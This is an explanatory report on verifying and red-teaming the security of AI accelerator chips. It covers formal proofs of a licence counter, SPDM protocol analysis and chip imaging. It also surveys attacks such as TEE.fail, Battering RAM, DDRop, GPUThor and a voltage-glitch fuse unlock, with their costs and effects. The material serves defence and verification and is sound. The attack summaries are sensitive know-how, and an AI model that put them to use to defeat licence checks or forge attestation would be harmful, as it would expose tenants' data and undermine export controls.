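A mistake in the design could let an owner run the chip without a licence and without breaking open the enclosure. Testing can miss such a mistake because it covers only some of the possible cases. A single 64-bit input has about 18 quintillion possible values, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every case. It starts with a model, which is a precise description of the states a system can be in and the steps between them, and a property, which is a statement that should always be true. A program then tries to show that the property holds in every state the model can reach. If the property doesn't hold, the program may return a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that violates it. Thoughtworks' *Formal verification* describes two common approaches: model checking,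 which explores the possible states systematically, and theorem proving, which derives the property by logic.

### A licence counter with three properties

A simplified version of the proposed licence circuit can serve as an example. It stores an allowance *a* and a nonce *n*, which here is just a counter. One of two things happens at each step:

- A licence arrives. If it has the authoriser's valid signature on *n*, the circuit adds *L* to *a* and 1 to *n*. Otherwise nothing changes.
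- The chip asks to run an operation. If *a* is above zero, the protected logic runs and *a* falls by 1. Otherwise nothing happens.

The designer wants to prove three properties:

1. The protected logic runs only while *a* is above zero.
2. The allowance rises only when a valid signature on the current nonce arrives.
3. The circuit never accepts the same licence twice.

Suppose the designer makes a small mistake, and the circuit replaces the nonce when the allowance runs out instead of when it accepts a licence. A tester who used up a licence and presented it again would see the circuit reject it, as it should. With licences worth two operations each, a model checker would return this counterexample:

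| Step | Input | Nonce afterwards | Allowance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | Licence for nonce 7 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | The same licence again | 7 | 4 |

An owner could keep topping up the allowance this way and never need another licence. The first two properties still hold, because the signature is valid and the nonce is current. If the designer had specified only those two, the circuit would have passed the check without being able to enforce licence renewal.

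With a 32-bit allowance and a 128-bit nonce, the correct circuit has 2¹⁶⁰ states, or about 10⁴⁸, which is too many to examine one at a time. The designer can instead use induction, which means showing that a statement is true at the start and that no step can make it false. For the third property, a suitable statement is that every licence accepted so far was for a number below *n*.

The statement is true at the start because the circuit has accepted no licences. When the circuit accepts a licence for *n*, the nonce becomes *n* + 1, which is above every number used so far. Running an operation changes neither the nonce nor the list of accepted licences. A used licence is therefore always for a number below the current nonce, so the circuit will reject it.

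This proof doesn't account for the counter's fixed size in the real circuit, a gap that a checker would find. An 8-bit nonce goes back to 0 after 255, and then the first licence works again. A 128-bit nonce would never reach its largest value in practice, but the designer has to state this as an assumption or make the circuit stop at that value.

### Circuit logic and information flow

Engineers describe a circuit in code before the chip is made, and a checker can work on that code. In *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, Islam, Tabassum and colleagues note that finding a flaw at this stage can avoid an expensive new version of the chip. They also warn that these checking methods scale poorly, so engineers usually apply them to small blocks. OpenTitan's public code, for example, includes formal checks of individual blocks such as the interrupt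 controller.

The licence counter is small enough to prove correct, but the signature check inside it is much harder because it does long calculations on 256-bit numbers. The usual solution is to replace the signature check in the model with a box that outputs "valid" or "invalid", and to verify the arithmetic separately. The proof of the counter then assumes that the box never outputs "valid" for a forged signature.

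Someone also has to prove that the counter is the only way to switch on the protected logic. This is easier if the security circuits are separate from the rest of the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving a guarantee processor its own blocks on the accelerator, whose design the manufacturer could publish for outside audit without revealing the rest of the chip.

Information flow needs a different kind of property, because a single run can't show whether a secret influenced the result. The checker compares two copies of the circuit that receive the same public input *x* but hold different secrets *k*₁ and *k*₂. The secret has no influence if, for every choice of these values,

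output(*x*, *k*₁) = output(*x*, *k*₂)

This rule is too strict for most security circuits. In one version of Petrie's off-switch, the circuit shares a secret AES key with the authoriser, and whether it accepts a licence must depend on that key. The designer can exempt the accept-or-reject result and require everything else to match.

If the model treats the time taken as an output, the comparison can also reveal timing leaks. Suppose the circuit compares a 16-byte licence with the correct value one byte at a time and stops at the first difference. The time to rejection then shows how many leading bytes were right, so an attacker needs at most 4,096 guesses (16 × 256) instead of up to 2¹²⁸. Two copies with different keys would reject the same licence at different times, which the checker would report.

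### Firmware

The best-known proof of low-level software is for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code. The proof shows that the code does what its specification requires, a much stronger result than showing that it doesn't crash. At the same rate, proving the 12,854 lines of trusted software in the sNPU design correct would take about 30 person-years.

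There is some evidence that such effort improves security. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which expert hackers tried to take over a helicopter's flight-control software. Its developers had used formal methods, and every attempt failed.

NVIDIA has written some of its security firmware in SPARK, a programming language designed for proving that code is correct. Programmers state conditions in the code, and a tool checks that they always hold. The simplest proofs rule out errors such as writing past the end of a buffer, and stronger ones show that the program behaves as specified. Because NVIDIA's security firmware is closed-source, customers can't check which properties the company has proved for the version on their GPUs.

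In 2022, researchers at Columbia University and Arm published a correctness proof for a prototype of the firmware that isolates Arm's confidential virtual machines. The proof covers several processor cores running the firmware at once, which is difficult because their steps can interleave in many ways. A tenant should still ask whether a proof covers the firmware that ships, which can differ greatly from a prototype.

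Proofs also need maintenance. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes SPARK code that passed its proof seven years earlier but no longer passes with the latest version of the tool, even though the code is still correct. Ochem, chief product officer at AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, expected the repair to take several days and gave the job to an AI agent. For an accelerator, this work would recur with firmware updates, and a manufacturer in a hurry to fix a flaw might be tempted to ship the update before repairing the proof.

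### The handshake between host and GPU

Two correct programs can still be insecure if the protocol between them is flawed. The H100 and its driver agree on keys through a standard called the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). To verify a protocol like this, researchers model an attacker who controls the network and can read, delete, alter or replay any message. They usually assume the cryptography is perfect, so the attacker can't decrypt a message or forge a signature without the key.

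*Formal Analysis of SPDM*, by Cremers, Dax and Naska, presents the first formal models of the three modes of SPDM 1.2.1. The specification and open-source libraries were already public but had no significant security analysis. The researchers used Tamarin, a tool that can cover any number of simultaneous sessions. They proved, among other things, that a host receives authentic measurements from the device and that secrets in the certificate-based key exchange stay confidential.

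These proofs were correct, but they treated each mode separately, and a real device can support several modes at once. When the same researchers later modelled the modes together in Tamarin, they found an attack that combined messages from different modes to break authentication in the mode where both sides already share a key. The standard's developers adopted a fix.

The licence counter has a similar flaw. Its nonce is a plain counter, so two chips can both be waiting for a licence for nonce 7. An owner could use one licence on both chips, or on thousands. All three properties still hold on each chip, because no chip accepts the licence twice. A protocol model with two chips would expose the flaw, and including the chip's identity in the message that the authoriser signs would fix it.

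Protocol designers can do this work before deployment. *PRA-TLS* (2026) proposes a way for a client application that communicates with a trusted execution environment to prove what code it is running. The paper includes a Tamarin analysis and publishes the model so that others can repeat the analysis.

### Cheaper proofs

The human effort that proofs require is falling quickly because AI models can now write them. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project in which the AI developer Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), an average of about 1.5 million per library.

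The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years needs some care, because these proofs cover much less. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that particular test programs, given inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux, exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The faulty licence counter would pass such a test, because it accepts the same licence twice without crashing.

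Even so, this kind of proof would be valuable for an accelerator's firmware, since attackers often take control of a program through a memory error. The proofs also cover the compiled code that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. That is especially useful for a boot ROM, which the manufacturer can't repair later.

Nobody will read 1.5 million lines of proof, but a small program called a proof checker can check them. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof. The checker could have bugs of its own, as Lean, a widely used one, has had. Programmers have written Lean's core in several languages, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Running a proof through more than one version helps, because the versions are unlikely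 to share the same bug.

Theorem's *lf-lean* reports an even larger saving. AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language to another with about two person-days of human effort, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. That is more than 300 times less effort, but the company made the by-hand estimate itself, and textbook exercises are much tidier than firmware.

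Public results like these are scarcer for hardware because accelerator designs are mostly secret, which leaves outsiders little to work on. Islam and colleagues found in 2025 that existing verification tools focus on performance and general correctness, and that there was no standard platform for checking the security of accelerators. Circuit descriptions are also code, so AI should be able to write proofs about small open designs such as Caliptra. However, success with software libraries doesn't show how well this would work.

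Size is a reasonable guide to what to verify first. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* identifies widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk candidates. The trusted software in sNPU would easily fall under that limit, but an ordinary NPU driver might not. This is a good reason to keep a guarantee processor simple and leave the driver outside the part that everyone has to trust.

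### Getting the properties right

A proof is useful only if it proves the right properties. Suppose the licence counter stores its allowance in 8 bits, which can hold at most 255. If the owner has 250 operations left and adds a licence worth 10, the total wraps around to 4. The owner has lost 246 operations, but the circuit still satisfies all three properties, because they protect only the authoriser. An honest owner would want a fourth property, that accepting a licence never reduces the allowance.

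As proofs get easier to produce, more of the work will be in writing the properties. Metz similarly argues in *After reinventing maths, can AI fix software bugs?* that AI can verify software only after someone has specified how it should behave.

An experiment with known bugs suggests that trying to prove code correct exposes more bugs when the prover has a good specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using AI to find bugs that break a program's implicit rules. In one, the model tried to write an informal proof that the code was correct. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that this method found 8 of 21 known bugs when the model had to work out the rule itself, and all 21 when the researchers supplied it.

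The same project found a flaw in Caliptra's update process that could let the root of trust run unverified firmware. The chip should run only the exact firmware whose signature it has checked. Proving this rule is harder than stating it, because the proof has to cover every way new firmware can reach the processor, including updates while the chip is running.

This division of labour is convenient for a treaty because officials and engineers from both states could debate a few pages of properties, and each side could then run its own checker on the proofs.

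### What the model leaves out

A proof also doesn't cover events missing from the model. The licence counter's model doesn't include power cuts. If the real circuit keeps its nonce in ordinary memory, turning the power off and on resets the nonce to zero, and the owner can reuse old licences. Adding a "power fails" step to the model would reveal this flaw, but only if the designer thinks to include it. Designers can also easily forget to model test modes and debugging connections.

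The formal model may also differ from the product. Anthropic and several partners built FlashProve, a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes three versions of the system: the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs. The team doesn't promise that they match. It did write a slow verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast everyday one on every test proof. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that the versions match. For hardware, checking the actual circuit code instead of a separate model of it avoids much of this problem.

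Power use and electromagnetic signals are normally outside the model too, so a circuit with a valid information-flow proof may still leak its key to someone with a probe. Islam and colleagues describe tools that estimate a circuit's power use from simulations and look for leaks before manufacture. These tools can find some problems, but their estimates do not replace measurements of the finished chip.

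Faults threaten the licence counter more directly, because a voltage disturbance can defeat a correctly designed signature check, as it can during secure boot. A designer can model such faults by letting any one bit flip at any time. The model checker would soon return a counterexample in which the signature check's result flips from "invalid" to "valid". Requiring two separate checks to agree would fix that, but the model checker would then find that flipping a bit in the stored allowance also defeats the counter, so the allowance needs protection too.

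The result would be a proof that no single flipped bit can defeat the circuit, but it wouldn't cover an attacker who can flip two at once. Islam and colleagues make the same criticism of SoFI, a tool that assesses designs against specified kinds of fault, because an attacker may use a method the specification doesn't include.

### Comparing finished chips with the design

Even a complete proof applies only to the design, and a factory could make something different. Design software turns the circuit code into a network of logic gates and then into a layout, the drawing that the factory follows. As a first check, another program can prove that the gates do the same thing as the original code, which exposes a mistake or a malicious change in the design software before manufacture.

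After that, inspectors have to choose some finished chips at random, remove the packaging and grind away the material one layer at a time. A scanning electron microscope takes thousands of overlapping pictures of each layer. Software joins them into one image, then compares every cell, a small standard group of transistors, with the cell the layout specifies there.

Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tested this in 2023 on four chips with feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. They made 40 small changes to the design files so that the genuine chips no longer matched them, and a separate team tried to find the differences. The team found 37, and the three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also wrongly flagged about 500 of roughly 1.5 million cells.

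Those are good results, but an accelerator would be much harder to check. The H100's features are far smaller than 28 nanometres, and the misses suggest that accuracy falls as features shrink. At the same rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms, and someone would have to examine each one or improve the software. Some malicious changes, such as altering the chemical treatment of the silicon without changing any shapes, may not appear in ordinary images.

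Imaging the chip would also be slow. The H100's silicon covers 814 square millimetres. At 5 nanometres per pixel, an image of one layer would have about 33 trillion pixels, and a microscope that recorded 10 million pixels per second would take 38 days to capture it. The chip has more than a dozen layers, although inspectors could save time by using several microscopes or faster ones.

The number of chips to image depends on how the factory cheated. A change to the masks, the templates used to print the circuits, affects every chip made with them, so carefully examining one chip could be enough. If the factory secretly made a separate batch, inspectors would need a random sample. Each examination destroys the chip, so at $30,000 per chip, the 300-chip sample from the earlier example would cost $9 million in chips alone.

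Inspectors could save time by concentrating on the security circuits. Petrie's security blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100, and one microscope could image that area in under five hours per layer. However, a factory could defeat the licence check without changing the blocks, by adding a wire that bypasses them, so inspectors would also need to image every place where the blocks connect to the rest of the chip.

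## Attacking the design on purpose: red-teaming

A red team is a group of specialists whom a manufacturer, buyer or government asks to defeat the chip's security and report how they did it. The team looks for weaknesses that nobody thought to describe, which proofs and chip inspections can miss because they look for departures from an existing description.

### From documents to finished chips

Red-teaming can start before there is a circuit to test. In a design review, the team reads the specification, lists every secret and security check, and works out who could reach each one. Someone reviewing the licence counter might ask what happens to the nonce when the power fails. Mistakes are easiest to fix at this stage because the designer only has to change a document.

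Once engineers have written the circuit code, the team can attack it in simulation. A common method is fuzzing, which means feeding the design huge numbers of partly random inputs and watching for misbehaviour. Islam and colleagues describe a fuzzer that automatically finds timing leaks in processor designs.

A team that finds nothing may be bad at finding bugs. To measure this, someone outside the team can plant known bugs in the code, such as the licence counter's late change of nonce. If the team finds *f* of *m* planted bugs and also *r* real ones, the total number of real bugs is roughly *rm*/*f*. A team that finds 16 of 20 planted bugs and eight real ones has probably missed about two. This assumes that real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, which is optimistic because people can only plant the kinds of bugs they have thought of.

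Hack@DAC is a public contest of this kind, in which teams search an open chip design for planted security bugs. It drew 54 teams in 2018. Researchers involved in the contest also tested leading commercial verification tools on 31 such bugs, and the tools found only about half. Bounties, by contrast, reward people for finding real bugs. In 2018, Intel paid $100,000 to two researchers for new variants of Spectre, a side-channel attack on CPUs. A bounty attracts people the manufacturer would never have hired, but there is no record of how many tried and failed.

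The next tests use a prototype, which is either a reprogrammable chip loaded with the design or a chip from an early factory batch. A factory prototype runs at full speed, but testers can see much less of what happens inside it than in simulation. They can now measure its power use and disturb its clock or voltage. On an accelerator, they also need to know what a fault does to the AI model. Islam and colleagues mention NVBitFI, a software tool that flips bits in programs running on NVIDIA GPUs to study the effect.

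In the last stage, testers attack the finished product in a laboratory, with its fuses set and its test connections closed. They may open the package and destroy several samples. According to Islam and colleagues, this testing depends heavily on human expertise, especially against attacks nobody has seen before. Finding a flaw in the silicon is most expensive at this stage, because the manufacturer may already have sold thousands of chips.

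### Rules to settle first

The buyer's threat model should determine the scope of the red-team test. If the manufacturer sets the scope, the testers may never try the attacks it has excluded. For example, a hospital that worries about the operator's technicians needs a test in which the testers can handle the running machine.

The rules should also specify the team's access, including source code, signing tools, spare chips and any passwords. Giving testers the source code is realistic because a state might steal it. It also lets them spend their time on attacks instead of reconstructing the design, which Gu and colleagues had to do for the H100.

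The budget should cover equipment, sample chips and working time, with some left over for testing repairs. The stopping rule should set when the work ends, for example after 200 person-days. Stopping at the first successful attack is a mistake, because the manufacturer may fix that one path and leave others open.

Disclosure rules are harder to agree on after the team has found a flaw, because the manufacturer then has a reason to delay. The rules should state who is told first, how long they have to respond and what the team may publish. A fixed deadline works well for a flaw that an update can repair. If no repair is possible, publication still warns buyers, but it also helps attackers for as long as the chips remain in use.

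### TEE.fail

The best recent example of such an attack is *TEE.fail*, in which independent researchers Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked the server CPUs that run confidential virtual machines. The GPU's own protection depends on these CPUs.

The team built a memory interposer to observe the CPU's memory traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, but theirs cost less than $1,000, mostly because they bought old equipment second-hand. They also needed control of the host's software and physical access to the machine, both of which a dishonest operator already has. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time for the attack at about 15 minutes.

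The researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that had every security update and the highest trust rating. With that key, they could sign a false report for any computer, including one with no protection. According to the survey, one of their forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed Intel's check.

They then took a genuine attestation report from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer and presented it as their own. Two applications, a programming notebook and a chat program for language models, accepted it and ran without any hardware protection. A user who had carefully checked both reports would have sent private data to a machine that the operator could read freely.

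In addition to the attestation key, the team extracted a private key directly from the protected memory of a machine running Secret, a blockchain network that keeps its transactions private. They used it to obtain the master key shared by all the machines that run the network. This showed that protecting Intel's attestation key better would not solve the problem. The team also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. Those processors have a feature that prevents the host's software from reading encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop a device on the memory connection from reading it.

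### Two causes

The first cause is deterministic encryption. These server CPUs leave out the version number used in the memory encryption described earlier, so the ciphertext depends only on the key, the address and the data:

*c* = E(*K*, *a*, *p*)

The same data at the same address therefore always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't decrypt it directly but can see when a value repeats, and in some calculations the pattern of repetitions reveals a secret key.

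Intel deliberately accepted this weakness so that it could protect up to a terabyte of memory. Its earlier design for desktop processors didn't have the weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, and tracking versions for about 2,000 times as much memory adds a lot of overhead. A design review could have identified the risk before manufacture. Changing the encryption now would take new hardware. Intel told the researchers that it can't make the change with a microcode update, which alters some of a processor's internal instructions.

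The second cause is that nothing tied the GPU's report to a particular virtual machine. The report shows that a genuine GPU in confidential mode answered a fresh nonce, but not that this GPU is attached to the virtual machine that will do the tenant's work.

This gap appears to be only partly closed. NVIDIA now describes an attestation service that checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements, but checking both doesn't prove that they came from the same computer. Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have drafted a common format for the combined result. The July 2026 version, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), has an optional field for recording whether all the components are provably bound to each other, and "unknown" is a permitted value. The document is an individual draft, not an adopted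 standard. It also assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink, an assumption that excludes most large models.

Some companies have developed their own ways to link the CPU's and GPU's reports. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes putting the GPU's report inside the CPU's signed report, so that a verifier receives one statement covering both. If the CPU's report is genuine, this should stop an operator from using a report from a GPU in another computer.

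It wouldn't stop an attacker with a stolen Intel key, who could put any GPU report inside a forged CPU report. Even a perfect link between the two would only force that attacker to obtain a real GPU. The supposedly confidential virtual machine would still be an ordinary one, so the operator could read the data there before it reached the GPU. This makes the first cause more serious.

### Battering RAM and DDRop

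Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham reached similar results with even cheaper equipment, a module called Battering RAM that cost less than €50. Intel acknowledges that the module let them read and write any memory protected by SGX, Intel's technology for isolating single programs, and that the method can also expose attestation keys. Battering RAM worked on DDR4, the previous generation of server memory, whereas TEE.fail worked on the current generation, DDR5.

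Battering RAM also shows why a red team should test repairs. An earlier attack by some of the same researchers, BadRAM, made two addresses lead to the same place in memory. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD responded by checking for such duplicates when the machine starts. Battering RAM created the duplicates after this check, while the machine was running. This defeated the firmware defences added after BadRAM, according to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the announcement of a talk on both attacks.

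In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed an attack that alters DDR5 traffic at full speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers could only observe traffic and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. The attack uses a small circuit board that takes minutes to install and drops some writes, so the processor keeps reading old data as if it were current. The old data decrypts correctly, and the CPU has no version number that would show it is out of date.

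On Intel's processors, the researchers used DDRop to take full control of a confidential virtual machine and forge its attestation reports. The effect on AMD's processors was more limited. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the board costs under $200 and that the team has released its design and code.

### The vendors' answer

Intel and AMD don't dispute these results, but both consider them out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the work extends to three generations of its server processors and maintains the company's earlier position on physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations. Both companies gave a similar answer about DDRop.

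As a result, Intel did not assign TEE.fail a CVE number (the identifier security teams use to track known flaws), according to the Ritual engineer's survey. A buyer who relied on a CVE database could miss a weakness that will last as long as the hardware.

A vendor will sometimes act on an attack that it considers out of scope, as AMD did when it added a start-up check for duplicate addresses. AMD was probably willing to add the check because it could do so in firmware, whereas changing the memory encryption requires a new processor.

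### Lists of trusted machines

If the hardware can't resist someone who opens the machine, a tenant can try to use only machines that attackers can't reach. The simplest method is to keep a list of processors in known, guarded buildings. Several blockchain projects adopted such lists after TEE.fail. Some of them had previously let anyone with a valid attestation report join, wherever the machine was.

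*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a more convenient version. Every server CPU of this kind has a unique identifier. The organisation that runs the machine signs a certificate containing that identifier, and the tenant's verifier checks that the same identifier appears in the attestation evidence. A key that an attacker extracts from their own machine fails this check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to a CPU that the organisation hasn't certified. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate as soon as it sells or loses a machine.

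In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes an alternative that requires a second signed statement from a real or virtual security chip belonging to the cloud provider's platform. Sakurai reports that producing this statement takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. Intel's own scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, resembles TEE Anchor but covers only Intel processors.

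SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports a related flaw. Researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to an encrypted connection, and none prevented an attacker from showing the client a genuine machine and then receiving the client's data on another. Sakurai argues that a list would also help here, because an attacker would first have to extract a key from a machine on it.

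All these schemes depend on the organisation's guards and staff, and Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the listed machines. That is acceptable for a hospital that trusts its cloud company's building security but fears an impostor. The schemes don't protect against a technician who has 15 minutes alone with the server. They would fail completely under a treaty, because the organisation signing the certificates would be the one under inspection.

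### Attacks on accelerators

Interposers work on memory modules that plug into a socket. An H100's HBM is inside the chip package, so none of these devices could reach it. The strongest recent attacks on GPUs themselves exploited their memory, firmware and power supply.

Rowhammer is an attack in which a program accesses one row of memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, corrupting data the program never touched. Researchers at the University of Toronto used it against NVIDIA GPUs in GPUHammer (2025) and GPUBreach (2026). Turning on error correction, as NVIDIA recommended, stopped both attacks. Error correction stores extra bits so that the memory can repair small errors.

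A third attack, GPUThor, defeats error correction as well. If enough bits flip together, the correction circuit can change the data to a wrong value. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reports that GPUThor let an ordinary GPU program take full control of the host machine when tested on four Ampere-generation workstation cards. The attacker needed only permission to run a program. On one card, the attack also forced a reset about every two hours, and within a day the card reported that it needed replacement.

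The team told NVIDIA about the attack in April 2026 and waited almost four months before publishing. There was still no patch when TechRadar reported it. The affected cards use a different kind of memory from the HBM in data-centre GPUs, so the result doesn't show that an H100 is vulnerable. Even so, a company shouldn't assume its GPUs are safe just because error correction is on.

MOLE, which targets Arm's Mali GPUs, was the first practical attack to break a GPU's trusted execution environment through malicious firmware, according to Hasan. Mali GPUs are common in phones and small devices. Data-centre GPUs that check their firmware's signature should resist this particular attack.

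A result from November 2026 raises doubts about using fuses to restrict what a chip can do. NVIDIA's CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency-mining card, contains the same silicon as the A100 data-centre GPU, with much of its memory and computing capacity switched off. A researcher who publishes as Kate disturbed the chip's voltage during start-up and changed fuses that should have been locked. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reports that this gave an 8-gigabyte card access to 80 gigabytes of memory and more compute cores than an A100 has. The claim that the unlocked card outperforms an A100 rests on a single benchmark. Two months earlier, *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026) had presented another way to unlock the card, which made 64 gigabytes available.

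Many of the protections in earlier sections rely on values stored in fuses. An attacker who can only burn more fuses can't lower a minimum firmware version or erase the manufacturer's key. But some fuses turn a protection off when burned, such as the one that disables Caliptra's rollback check. The A100's design is older than the root of trust NVIDIA introduced with Hopper, so newer chips may resist this attack. A red team should test whether they do, and a regulator should do the same before approving a chip whose performance is limited only by fuses.

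### Scoring a break

After a successful attack, a designer needs to know how much it cost to break the first chip, how much it costs to break each additional one, whether one stolen key compromises many chips, and whether the manufacturer can repair the flaw in chips it has already sold.

| Attack | Access | Equipment for the first break | Each further machine or card | What one success opens | Repair in the field |
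|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Host software and memory modules | Under $1,000 | About 15 minutes | False reports for any number of machines | Intel can revoke a stolen key but can't change the encryption |
| Battering RAM | Host software and memory modules | Under €50 | A module in each machine | Protected memory on that machine, possibly including attestation keys | Needs new hardware |
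| DDRop | Host software and brief physical access | Under $200 | Minutes to install | Virtual machines on that host | No simple patch |
| GPUThor | Permission to run a GPU program | None | Running the program again | The host computer | No patch when reported |
| Fuse attack on the CMP 170HX | Possession of the card | Not reported | A new attack on each card | That card | Not reported |

The equipment prices understate the cost of the first break because they leave out the researchers' time. If a team spends two person-years on an attack, at $250,000 per person-year, and $1,000 on equipment, the first break costs $501,000. Once the team publishes its design, a competent follower might need only a month, which would cost about $22,000 including the equipment. A score should therefore give the cost both before and after publication.

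AI will probably reduce the first of these costs. Kate reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra designed the circuit board for the fuse attack, a job that would otherwise have required an experienced engineer. A manufacturer that estimated an attack's cost in 2024 should estimate it again.

The cost of attacking each additional chip matters most for licensing. If an attack takes 15 minutes per machine, one technician could repeat it on 10,000 machines in 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of working time. At $100 an hour, the labour would cost $25 per machine. A licence check that an owner could defeat so cheaply would be useless against smugglers, since Petrie's threat model includes attackers who can spend $100,000 per chip.

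An attacker may need only one stolen key to defeat attestation. TEE.fail scores very badly because a tenant who accepts any genuine Intel machine will accept a forged report signed with a key from any such machine. Intel can revoke a key once it learns of the theft, but a careful thief won't publish the key, and can extract another from a second machine if the first is revoked. But a stolen key doesn't expose data on other people's servers, so the score should list what the key can forge separately from what it can decrypt.

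### When an attack fails

Before TEE.fail, companies that used these processors often argued that physical attacks needed expensive equipment and a controlled laboratory. There were no cheap attacks to disprove this, mostly because few people had tried to build one.

A simple calculation shows how much a failed attack should count. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a probability *p* that a chip has a serious flaw, and a red team would find such a flaw with probability *d*. If the team finds nothing, the probability that the flaw exists becomes

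*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If *p* is 50% and a red team finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls to 47% if the test had a one-in-ten chance of finding it, and to 9% if the chance was nine in ten. The report would be the same in both cases, so a buyer who doesn't know *d* can't tell which probability applies.

Nobody can measure *d* exactly, but a report can help readers estimate it. It should state the number of person-days, the testers' experience, their equipment, the source code they could read and the number of chips they could destroy. It should also list the attacks they tried and the share of planted bugs they found. "No successful attack in two weeks, without source code or physical access" is an honest result, but a treaty inspector can infer almost nothing from it about what a state could do in a year.

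Published research has the same limitation. Islam and colleagues found in 2025 that security researchers had concentrated on GPUs and paid little attention to Google's TPUs, while chips built for language models, such as Groq's, were still unexplored. The smaller number of published attacks on TPUs and language-model chips is therefore poor evidence that they are safer than NVIDIA's GPUs.
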